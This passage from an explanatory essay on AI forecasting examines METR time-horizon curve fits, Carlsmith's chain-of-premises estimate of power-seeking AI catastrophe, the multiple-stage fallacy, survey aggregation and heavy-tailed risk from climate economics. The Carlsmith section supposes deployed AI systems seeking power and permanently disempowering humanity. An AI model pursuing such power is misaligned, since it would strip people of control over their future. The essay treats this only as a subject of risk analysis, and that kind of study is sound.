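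Some of the speed-up could also come from measuring task difficulty by how long humans take. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. METR estimates a horizon of about 5 minutes for GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Leading models therefore passed through the range where difficulty hardly rises when the doubling time was shortest. If Fithian is right, steady improvement in ability would have looked like acceleration at that point and like a slowdown afterwards.

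### Four curves that fit equally well

The February 2026 LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* tests several growth curves on the version 1.1 data. It uses an item response model, a standard tool in educational testing that estimates each student's ability, each exam question's difficulty, and how sharply each question separates strong students from weak ones. Here the students are AI models and the questions are METR's tasks. A task's difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time people need to complete it, but also has a random part, because tasks that take people equally long may not be equally hard for AI.

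The post then models four ways ability could change over time. Ability is on the same logarithmic scale as task length, so a straight line in ability means exponential growth in the horizon. A quadratic curve gives superexponential growth, a power law can grow faster or slower than an exponential, and a saturating curve levels off in an S shape.

To compare the four curves, the author used a leave-one-out score. In principle, this hides each result in turn, predicts it from the others, and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities given to the actual results. The four scores were within about 6 points of each other, which the author considered too close to choose between the curves. Their Brier scores were all about 0.067, but their forecasts were very different. The dates below are averages for each curve, with the 95% interval in brackets. The author takes 125 years as the horizon that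 the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder would need.

| Ability over time | One month at 50% success | 125 years at 50% success | 125 years at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) | August 2034 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) | December 2030 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) | September 2031 |
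| Saturating | almost never | almost never | almost never |

The similar scores are not very surprising, because hiding one task result leaves all the AI model's other results in place, and those show its ability whatever the growth curve looks like. The amount of evidence about the curve's shape depends on the number of AI models, and METR had re-tested only 14 on the new suite by January. A stricter test would fit each curve to the models released before some date and predict how later ones perform, as Roodman did with world output.

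The author acknowledges that the intervals are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known. The author let AI coding assistants choose the priors and did not check how much that choice affected the results, despite warning in the post that the forecasts depend heavily on priors.

Thomas Kwa, one of METR's researchers, replied that METR has data back to GPT-2 in 2019, and that some of these curves would probably fit the earlier trend badly. He guessed that the straight line and a power law slightly steeper than it would fit the whole period best. When the author added the older models, the scores moved even closer together, to within about 3 points. The older models also produced a visible kink, which none of the smooth curves fitted well. The longer record may therefore favour a change of pace over any of the four curves, but the author did not test a curve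 with a break in it.

### The dispute over 80% success

The same post claimed that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. It distinguished between a task of average difficulty for its length and a task picked at random from all tasks of that length. The difference is large because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty. The post estimated that a one-hour task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as an average task of almost five hours. Very hard tasks lower the success rate on random tasks, so a model reaches 80% only when the tasks are much shorter.

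Kwa answered that METR's method is closer to the random-task version, because its logistic curve is fitted to tasks of every difficulty at each length. The author withdrew the claim that METR was measuring tasks of average difficulty. Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition was right, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suspected that the author had mistaken errors in the estimated task lengths for real variation in difficulty. For the model Kwa thought was Claude Opus 4.5, the post gave 5 minutes for random tasks and 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty, while METR gave 42 minutes.

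This 22-fold range has a surprisingly small effect on the forecast, because it is only four to five doublings and the post's doubling time is 4.3 months. Switching from average to random tasks delays the 125-year horizon by 20 months on the linear curve and by 10 months on the quadratic. Switching from the linear to the quadratic curve moves the same date more, by almost three years at 80% on average tasks and by nearly four years on random ones.

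### More curves through the same points

In the 2025 critique of AI 2027, titotal fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable parameters. In the first, the AI 2027 curve, each doubling took 8.4% less time than the one before. The second accelerated more gently. Both fitted the data almost equally well, and better than the curves in the AI 2027 model, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite time horizon and the second a horizon of a few months.

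Statisticians often choose between models by penalising extra parameters, since a more flexible curve can fit noise in the data. That penalty can't separate these two curves because both have three parameters. It can still count against more complicated models, and titotal agreed with METR's decision to fit nothing more complicated than an exponential to 11 data points.

titotal also drew six curves to show how many stories one could tell about the same data, without endorsing any of them. The dates below are for Jurkovic's and Lifland's targets in the AI 2027 model.

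| Story | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 curve, but with each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027 model with Jurkovic's central estimates | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–2025 continues at a constant rate | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| titotal's gentler accelerating curve | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential | 2031 | 2035 |
| S-curve that levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

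When titotal published the critique in 2025, the curves' forecasts ranged from less than a year to never. The first two curves have since failed, because METR's 80% time horizon for Mythos Preview in May 2026 was 3.1 hours, far short of a month and a half. New data can therefore eliminate the most extreme curves fairly quickly, but the remaining four still give dates from mid-2027 to never.

### Why nobody can estimate the ceiling in advance

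An S-curve starts out almost exactly like an exponential. If E is the exponential it follows at first and K is its ceiling, a logistic S-curve has the formula:

H = E × (1 − H/K)

When the S-curve has reached a given percentage of its ceiling, it is therefore that same percentage below the exponential. At a horizon of 12 hours, it would be 1% below if the ceiling were 1,200 hours and 10% below if the ceiling were 120 hours. METR's error for a single model is often a factor of two, and the S-curve is not that far below the exponential until it reaches half its ceiling, where it bends.

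A trend fitted to many models is more precise than any single measurement, but telling 1% from 10% would still require far better data. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not fit an S-curve for much the same reason, since small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The AI 2027 forecast had the same problem with RE-Bench.

The saturating curve in the LessWrong post is hardly evidence that progress is about to stop, because its failure to reach a one-month horizon depends on a ceiling that the data barely constrain. The lack of any slowdown so far is also little evidence against a ceiling ten or a hundred times higher than current horizons.

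### Newer measurements

METR released new results on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but AI does worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

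Longer tasks should make estimates of recent horizons more reliable, but if AI improves at different speeds on coding and on judgement, adding open-ended tasks could change the shape of the curve. The trend could then be a straight line on the old suite but not on work like choosing a research direction, which matters greatly for automating AI research.

The strongest recent evidence of acceleration is METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which uses a different measure and includes results from unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that progress on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores was 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautioned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025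 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), grants that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after, but argues that newer, unreleased internal models rule this out. Outsiders can't fully check this because of Anthropic's redactions. Even if the acceleration is real, one year of faster progress fits both a lasting shift to a faster exponential rate and the start of growth whose rate keeps rising.

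### What the measurements settle

METR's 50% horizon has clearly grown, from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, roughly a 200-fold increase. Even fourfold errors at each end could not produce that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable. Counting people's failed attempts, for example, raised them by 28–47%.

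The doubling time could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because long tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test for this. A related concern from within METR is that most long tasks have only estimated lengths, so a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

The data also rule out some curves. For models released between 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In von Foerster's equation, B is 0 for an exponential and 1 for a hyperbola. The AI 2027 curve, as fitted by titotal, has a B of about 0.13, which is close enough to an exponential to fit METR's data almost perfectly. A curve that reaches infinity in finite time can therefore fit the data, provided that most of its acceleration comes after the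 period they cover.

The LessWrong author put a prior on the date of such a singularity and updated it on METR's data, but the posterior was almost the same as the prior. A singularity date estimated from these data therefore reflects the forecaster's prior, even if it comes out of a fitted model. The AI Futures Project's model also depends on prior assumptions. According to METR, changing only the parameter for how much easier each doubling gets can move the arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

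Later measurements could narrow this range. The LessWrong post's linear curve gives only a small chance that a model reaches a one-month horizon at 50% success before March 2028, so reaching it earlier would favour the superexponential curves. Reaching it in mid-2028 would do little to distinguish the linear, quadratic and power-law curves, because that date is within the 95% intervals of all three. METR would also need enough month-long tasks with reliable human completion times to know that a model had reached that horizon.

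## Multiplying conditional probabilities to estimate catastrophe

Even a reliable date for AGI would not tell anyone how likely a catastrophe is. That also depends on what people build, whether they can control it and how they react when something goes wrong, and none of these has a trend line to extend. Forecasters often multiply a chain of conditional probabilities instead, following the chain rule:

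P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) used a chain of six premises to estimate this risk by 2070.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The report is about what Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy, makes and carries out plans, and accurately models what it could gain from power over people. He defines an existential catastrophe as an event, such as extinction, that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity.

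| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the premises above | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
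| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on his own view of AI progress, which drew on Open Philanthropy's research, and did not argue for it in the report. He had doubts about the second because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work without planning. On the third, he expected ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems before anyone deployed them. On the fifth, he noted that a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls very far short of humanity permanently losing control.

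He rounded the product to 5% and said he would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking catastrophes that do not fit all six premises. For example, people might build power-seeking systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. The figure leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to harm each other.

In May 2022 he raised the estimate to more than 10%, but he does not seem to have published new probabilities for the premises. Raising each of the first five probabilities by only about a seventh, for example from 65% to 74% or from 40% to 46%, would increase the product from 5% to 10%.

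### How far the answer moves

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises gives 12%, and subtracting ten points from each gives 1.8%. A moderate disagreement of twenty points on each premise can therefore produce estimates that differ by more than a factor of six. When Carlsmith used his own low and high values, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

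Each premise can raise the result only by a limited amount, because no probability can exceed 100%, and the limit differs between premises. Someone who is certain that APS systems will be possible by 2070 gets 7.9% instead of 5.1%, so disagreement about arrival dates can raise Carlsmith's figure by only about half. Certainty about both the third and fifth premises would raise it to 32%. But any premise can lower the result almost to zero. A reader who gives the third premise 1% and accepts everything else gets 0.13%.

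Open Philanthropy asked outside experts to review a draft of Carlsmith's report. Carlsmith published twelve of the reviews, listed in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). The reviewers included Kokotajlo and Lifland, later of the AI Futures Project, and several philosophers. Nate Soares then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he agreed that the risk was at least 5%, but called that number "much too low". Open Philanthropy later paid the forecasting company Good Judgment to collect reviews from 21 superforecasters. Their questionnaire had an extra question about the multiple-stage fallacy, an objection to the whole method.

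### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky coined the term "multiple stage fallacy" after a famous forecast failed. In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at most a 50% chance at each and multiplied the chances to get 2%. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, according to the wiki article *Multiple Stage Fallacy*.

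The article's main explanation is that Silver did not condition enough on the earlier stages. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with an 80% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 20% chance. At the start, the candidate's chance of passing any given stage is 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a strong candidate passes all six stages 26% of the time and a weak one almost never does, so the actual chance is 13%. Each success makes it more likely that the candidate is strong, so the conditional probabilities rise from 50% to 68%, 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Estimating the fifth is hard because a forecaster has to imagine having already been surprised four times in a row and answer as though it had happened.

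A forecaster can also include a stage that turns out to be unnecessary. Silver's last stage was a fight at the party convention, but Trump won so many delegates that there wasn't one. Leaving out other routes to the same outcome also makes the estimate too low. Because people tend to avoid very high probabilities, anyone can make an event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages. If a forecaster gives each of ten stages 80% when the right figure is 98%, the product is 11% instead of 82%.

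Other mistakes make the answer too high. A detailed story can seem more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less probable. A forecaster who estimates the conclusion directly may overlook how many conditions it requires. Middling probabilities lower the answer when a forecaster multiplies steps, but raise it when the forecaster instead lists separate routes to disaster. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance of disaster, while ten at 1% give less than 10%.

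Ignoring dependence between steps can also make the estimate too high or too low. In Carlsmith's chain, a trillion dollars of damage would suggest that people are bad at controlling AI, which makes the next step, the fifth premise, more likely. But Carlsmith also expects such a disaster to lead to recalls, new laws and possibly bans, which make it less likely. Anyone estimating the probability of the fifth premise has to account for both effects, with no past cases from which to estimate either.

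### Replies to the objection

Yudkowsky concluded that forecasters should stop multiplying stages altogether. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied in a blog post, *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), that he had conditioned every step on the earlier ones and said so in a footnote. He saw no other route to revival worth including, since he gave physical revival without a brain scan less than a 0.1% chance. He also said he had not been looking for reasons to reject cryonics, since he had chosen in advance the probability at which he would sign up. He conceded that his first version had so many "other" categories that they alone gave a 75% chance of failure.

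jefftk also points out that businesses use the method all the time. To predict how many people will buy something, they estimate what share will complete each step towards the purchase and multiply. He says this works much better than guessing the final share. The example shows that there is nothing wrong with the arithmetic, but businesses can count how many of the people who reached one step went on to the next. Those counts are conditional probabilities, already correct for any dependence between steps. Carlsmith had no counts for any of his premises.

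Silver's failure is also weaker evidence than it looks. Events given a 2% chance sometimes happen, and even the article on the fallacy grants that a low early estimate for Trump may have been reasonable. As titotal notes, staged reasoning would have worked well for earlier outsiders who led the polls for a while and then collapsed.

Carlsmith discussed the problem in his report and tried to test for it by shortening the chain to three premises. He gave 65% to APS systems being possible, 35% to safe ones being much harder to build, and 20% to the unsafe ones causing an existential catastrophe. The product is again about 5%. He also reworded the premises to estimate the chance of avoiding disaster, and got 95%. These checks show little more than that he was consistent, because he already knew the longer version's result. He admitted that he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises.

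### Replacing each probability with a distribution

Carlsmith gave a single number for each premise, although he was very unsure of all of them. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by a health economist, replaces these numbers with distributions and gives a best estimate of 1.6%. The author wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the risk at 15% if AGI is invented and had said an estimate below 3% would change its plans.

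Forty-two people interested in AI risk answered a survey based on a version of Carlsmith's chain. This version assumes that AGI has been invented, drops the 2070 deadline, and adds a step to exclude disasters that someone deliberately orders an AI to cause. The average answers for the six steps were 97%, 73%, 63%, 85%, 57% and 87%, and their product is 18.7%.

The essay then uses a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord applied in 2018 to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations in such a large universe. For each of the six steps, a computer picks one person's answer at random, then it multiplies the six answers together. After 5,000 rounds, about half of the products were below 3%, and about one in 20 was 50% or more. The author concludes that we probably live in a low-risk world.

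The results are lopsided because probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so a high answer at one step cannot make up for a low answer at another. For example, four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% would leave that unchanged. To check the program, the author varied Carlsmith's own figures by at most 1%, and the results stayed close to the product of the original figures. With the actual answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, low-risk results again far outnumbered high-risk ones, so the reviewers must have disagreed widely about at least some of the premises.

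### Median, mean and geometric mean

The 1.6% comes from a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root, rather than an arithmetic mean. The author took the geometric mean of the odds, p/(1 − p), and converted the result back to a probability. Several readers objected to the use of a geometric mean when the essay appeared.

Suppose there are three equally likely kinds of world, each with a different risk of catastrophe.

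| Risk in the three worlds | Median | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01%, 10%, 40% | 10% | 16.7% | 1.9% |
| 0.0001%, 10%, 40% | 10% | 16.7% | 0.4% |

The arithmetic mean is the right probability to use for betting. Among 300 such worlds, 100 of each kind, about 50 would suffer a catastrophe, or one in six. An insurer who based premiums on 1.9% would go bankrupt. In the second row, an already negligible risk is even smaller. That change should not affect anyone's decision, but the geometric mean falls by more than three quarters.

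If the essay's 5,000 products describe possible worlds, the overall risk cannot be 1.6%, because the 5% of worlds with a risk of at least 50% contribute at least 2.5 percentage points by themselves. The arithmetic mean of all 5,000 was 9.65%. When the steps are sampled independently, this mean should be close to the product of the steps' arithmetic means, so replacing single numbers with distributions has not lowered the expected risk.

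The geometric mean of odds, which the essay uses, is a reasonable way to combine forecasts from different people. If they all see the same new evidence, each multiplies their odds by the same likelihood ratio, and the combined odds change by that ratio too. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities lacks this property. But the numbers being combined should be forecasts that people actually made. Each of the 5,000 products mixes answers from up to six people, and perhaps nobody believes that combination of answers.

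The choice of what to average, and when, changes the survey's answer more than anything the respondents disagreed about.

| How the survey answers are combined | Result |
|---|---|
| Direct question about the overall risk, geometric mean of odds | 23.2% |
| Geometric mean of odds for each step, then multiply | 18.7% |
| Multiply each person's own steps, then geometric mean of odds | about 2.3% |
| 5,000 random mixtures of steps, geometric mean of odds | 1.6% |
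| The same mixtures, arithmetic mean | 9.65% |

The geometric mean of odds gives great weight to answers near 0% or 100%. Many answers to the individual steps were near 100%, which raises the step averages and makes 18.7% too high. The extreme values among the final products are near zero, which lowers the 1.6% estimate. Much of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% therefore comes from the averaging method. When the author removed extreme answers to each step, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

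The first and third rows use the same people and the same kind of average, yet the overall risk is ten times higher when people estimate it directly than when they multiply their own probabilities for each step. Yudkowsky would say that breaking the risk into steps made them underestimate it. The essay's author could answer that people who estimate the risk directly forget how many things have to go wrong. The survey cannot settle this because it has no outcomes to compare with the answers.

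The random mixing adds another error, which the author acknowledges, because it treats answers to different steps as unrelated. Some people are pessimistic about every step and others about none. In the earlier example, one respondent might answer 80% to all six steps and another 20% to all six. Multiplying each respondent's own answers and averaging the two results gives 13%, but mixing their answers at random gives an average of 1.6%.

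### When uncertainty about a probability matters

The essay's main claim is that "means are misleading" and that readers should look at the whole distribution. It repeats Scott Alexander's example in which God flips a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The mean is five billion, but nobody should be surprised to see an empty sky, because a large average number of civilisations is compatible with a large chance of none. The probability of an empty sky, however, is still the arithmetic mean of 0% and 100%, which is 50%. A forecast of catastrophe is already a probability, so the example does not count against averaging it.

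For a single decision with no chance to learn more, only the mean estimate of the risk matters. A 10% risk calls for the same choice whether the forecaster is sure of the 10% or thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 19%. Her uncertainty matters when she can learn more before choosing. Suppose a precaution costs $5 and prevents a loss of $100. At 10%, she should pay for it. If she can first learn whether the risk is 1% or 19%, she pays only in the 19% case and accepts an expected loss of $1 in the other, so her average cost falls from $5 to $3. If she already knew the risk was exactly 10%, she would have nothing to learn and her cost would stay at $5.

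The author is therefore right to recommend research into which kind of world we live in. But the survey does not measure how much this research could reveal. Someone who answers 50% may think the outcome depends on chance events decades from now, or that the problem is already either easy or hopeless and we don't yet know which. Research before the decision could help only in the second case.

### Errors inside the steps

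All of these calculations take the answers to the separate steps as given. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal gives reasons to distrust those answers, including anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first numbers that come to mind. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey, the public's median estimate of the probability of extinction caused by AI was 2% when people answered in percentages, but one in 30 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples of rare events. Splitting the estimate into steps reduces the problem somewhat, since nobody has to judge a tiny probability directly. But if the right answer for one step is one in a million, people asked for a percentage may still say 1% or 5%.

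A wish to seem humble can have the same effect. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and gives the Yellowstone supervolcano a 5% chance of a major eruption within 50 years, because a lower number would sound overconfident. He treats his ignorance as evidence that an eruption is fairly likely, while the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. A small probability can be wrong by a factor of a thousand or a million without looking absurd, whereas large errors are easier to spot in guesses about ordinary quantities, such as a guess that Tanzania has 20 billion people.

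Good data on one step may not help much in estimating the others. Astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but not whether people would manage to deflect one. Errors also compound. If each of six estimates is typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, in random directions, the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 2.7. If all six are wrong in the same direction, it is wrong by a factor of about 11.

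Forecasters who influence each other are likely to err in the same direction. titotal describes how a prominent person's rough guess can become the moderate position, because others hesitate to stray far from it. Carlsmith admits that he and most of the people he discusses these questions with are unusually worried about AI. The respondents in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* came from online communities with a similar interest. Agreement within such a group is much weaker evidence than the same agreement among strangers.

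titotal concludes that the estimates are too uncertain to inform anyone. That is a reasonable verdict on the final product, but the separate steps can still show where people disagree. The 14 respondents who called themselves experts had an overall product of 29.6%, against 18.7% for the whole group. About three fifths of that gap, on a logarithmic scale, comes from a single step: whether AI that gains dangerous powers would go on to disempower humanity. The experts gave this 76% and the whole group 57%. On how hard it would be to build AI that does what people intend, they were only three points apart.

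## Heavy tails and the lessons of climate and epidemic forecasting

Carlsmith estimates the probability of catastrophe, which cannot exceed 100%, but damages, death tolls and waiting times have no upper limit, or one so high that a few extreme values can account for nearly all of the average. Climate economists and epidemic forecasters have argued at length about how to handle such quantities, usually with better data than AI forecasters have.

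### How rare values dominate an average

In a power-law tail, the chance that a quantity X exceeds x falls as a fixed power of x. If the tail starts at 1:

P(X > x) = x^(−α)

The smaller the exponent α, the heavier the tail. The mean is finite only if α is above 1, and the variance only if α is above 2. With α = 0.5 the median is 4, but the mean is infinite. An analyst can make it finite by truncation, which here means dropping every value above some cut-off M. The mean of the remaining values is their total contribution divided by their total probability:

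mean = (√M − 1) / (1 − 1/√M) = √M

| Cut-off M | Share of values dropped | Median of the rest | Mean of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 100 |
| 1 million | 0.1% | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 10 billion | 0.001% | 4.0 | 100,000 |

Raising the cut-off from a million to ten billion brings back fewer than one value in a thousand but multiplies the mean by a hundred. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because the average tends to keep rising as the sample grows. In a sample of 1,000 values, the largest is typically about two million, which alone adds 2,000 to the average. In a sample of 10,000, the largest typically adds about 20,000.

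In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) examined a large set of expert forecasts with known outcomes and found that the errors looked very heavy-tailed. His simulations showed that averages of samples from such distributions may never converge. Surveying more experts might therefore not make their mean predicted arrival date more reliable.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

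In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that heavy tails could undermine the usual way of weighing the costs and benefits of climate policy. He called his central result the "dismal theorem".

Let C be what people can consume about two centuries from now, after subtracting climate damage, as a multiple of today's consumption. Suppose the logarithm of C has a normal distribution with a known mean and standard deviation. Very bad outcomes are then extremely rare. A result at least five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million.

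If nobody knows the standard deviation s, a forecaster has to estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of n scientific studies. He gives each value of s a prior weight proportional to s^(−k), where a higher k means a stronger prior belief that s is small. After seeing the data, the forecaster averages the normal distributions for every value of s that remains possible. Large values of s are unlikely, but they account for most of the extreme outcomes, so the average has heavier tails than any of the normal distributions. The result is a Student-t distribution, whose density falls in the far tail as a power law with exponent n + k. With ten observations and k = 1, a result at least five estimated standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, some 900 times the normal figure. More observations make the tail thinner, but it remains a power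 law for any finite number of them.

The last step is to value extra consumption. Economists often assume that an extra unit is worth C^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, halving someone's consumption makes the next dollar worth four times as much to them. As the logarithm of C falls, this value grows exponentially, while the probability falls only as a power law. Their product therefore grows without limit, and the expected value of an extra unit of future consumption is infinite. There is then no finite expected loss to compare with the cost of a policy. *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck, 2010) points out that the theorem, read literally, implies that society should give up nearly 100% of GDP to reduce emissions.

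Weitzman did not recommend that. To get a finite answer, he set a floor under consumption, below which civilisation in effect dies, and tied the floor to λ, a measure of how much people would pay to lower the risk of that death. He put λ at very roughly 100 times yearly consumption for one person's life and expected it to be much higher for civilisation, but could not say how high. He proved that the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as λ does, however much data there is.

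His numerical example has λ = 1,000, η = 2 and a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends life. People should then be willing to pay 83% of their consumption to remove the risk. In his model, this share is qλ / (1 + qλ), where q is the probability of the catastrophe, which gives the following results for other values of λ.

| λ | Share of consumption worth paying to remove a 0.5% risk |
|---|---|
| 100 | 33% |
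| 1,000 | 83% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

Weitzman argues that a bound removes the infinity but makes the answer depend on the bound, which nobody knows how to choose. He later said he was far more committed to these basic ideas than to the formal model (Weitzman 2011).

He listed "runaway computer systems" among other possible catastrophes, along with pandemics, asteroids and nuclear proliferation. He thought climate change was more worrying than any of them, though he admitted this might be little more than intuition. His framework suggests a way to compare such risks. Asteroids have a high n, because astronomers know a good deal about orbits and past collisions. Genetically modified crops have a high k, because natural selection has tried a huge number of gene combinations and few spread. Advanced AI seems to have a low n and a low k, since there are no past takeovers to count and no accepted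 theory that limits what such systems could do.

The first half of the theorem therefore carries over well. A forecaster who has only a few cases for judging the size of her errors should use heavier tails than a normal distribution's. The second half carries over less directly, because a forecast of human extinction concerns one outcome of a fixed size. The expected loss is finite if the value of avoiding extinction is finite, but it depends equally on q and λ. Carlsmith's original 5% with λ = 100 gives the same 83% as Weitzman's 0.5% with λ = 1,000. Better estimates of the probability cannot settle the size of the expected loss while λ remains uncertain by a factor of ten or more.

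### Nordhaus's reply

William Nordhaus, who built one of the first models to combine the climate with the economy, answered that the theorem requires unusually strong assumptions. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), he uses building codes to show how tails can affect policy. Suppose planners who consider only earthquakes likely to occur once a century ban building within 100 metres of a fault, then repeat the analysis for rarer and larger earthquakes. If the best distance soon stops changing, the tail matters little. If it changes a lot but eventually settles, Nordhaus calls this weak tail dominance. Under strong tail dominance, the case Weitzman describes, the distance keeps growing and there is no best policy.

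Strong tail dominance requires the loss to become infinitely bad as consumption approaches zero. Nordhaus finds this unrealistic because it implies that a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were 1 in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive.

The theorem also requires the tail to be heavy enough relative to people's aversion to risk (η). To test this, Nordhaus examined declines in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output fell by more than half in 1.1% of the periods. The declines followed a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, though for collapses of more than 70% it was about 2.4, with a wide margin of error. Taking 3 as a representative exponent, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4 for the theorem to hold, which he considered higher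 than economists normally observe.

Nordhaus's threshold appears to be one too high. The value of an extra unit of consumption is 1/C raised to the power η, and if 1/C has a power-law tail, this value has a finite mean only when η is below the tail's exponent. An η of 3 would therefore be enough to make the mean infinite, or about 2.4 for the worst collapses. Pindyck (2013), in *Climate Change Policy*, gives 1.5 to at least 4 as a reasonable range for η in macroeconomics and finance. With Nordhaus's data, the theorem therefore applies over more of this range than he allowed. The data are also a poor guide to a global catastrophe, since a country in crisis can trade with its neighbours and receive aid from them.

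Nordhaus also tried to estimate an upper limit on how much the planet could warm. Ice cores from Vostok in Antarctica record temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. Because warming also releases carbon dioxide, the relationship between the two overstates how much warming carbon dioxide causes, so the records suggest that doubling carbon dioxide would cause at most about 12°C of warming. Weitzman had already answered this kind of argument by arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much harm the highest possible temperatures would do.

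Nordhaus also points out that an infinite expected loss does not by itself make any policy worthwhile. If no defence could stop the worst asteroids, those asteroids should have no effect on the choice of defence. Judging a precaution against AI catastrophe likewise requires an estimate of how much it would lower the chance of catastrophe, which a figure for p(doom) does not include.

Forecasts about AI have no data comparable to the ice cores or the 188 countries. Nordhaus could at least check his assumptions about tails against physical records and thousands of observations. People forecasting AI outcomes can study ordinary software failures or technological accidents, but before using them to estimate the risk of an AI takeover, they would have to show that a takeover belongs to the same distribution.

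### What a limit on losses changes

Pindyck accepts that the tail may be heavy but denies that losses can become infinitely bad. He compares two distributions for warming by the end of the century that both give about a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C: an exponential, which has a thin tail, and a power law with an exponent of 4/3.

| Warming of at least | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 36% | 23% |
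| 4.5°C | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| 10°C | 0.67% | 4.1% |
| 20°C | 0.0045% | 1.7% |

The heavy-tailed distribution assigns a lower probability to moderate warming and a far higher probability to extreme warming. Pindyck knew of no data that could show which kind of distribution was right.

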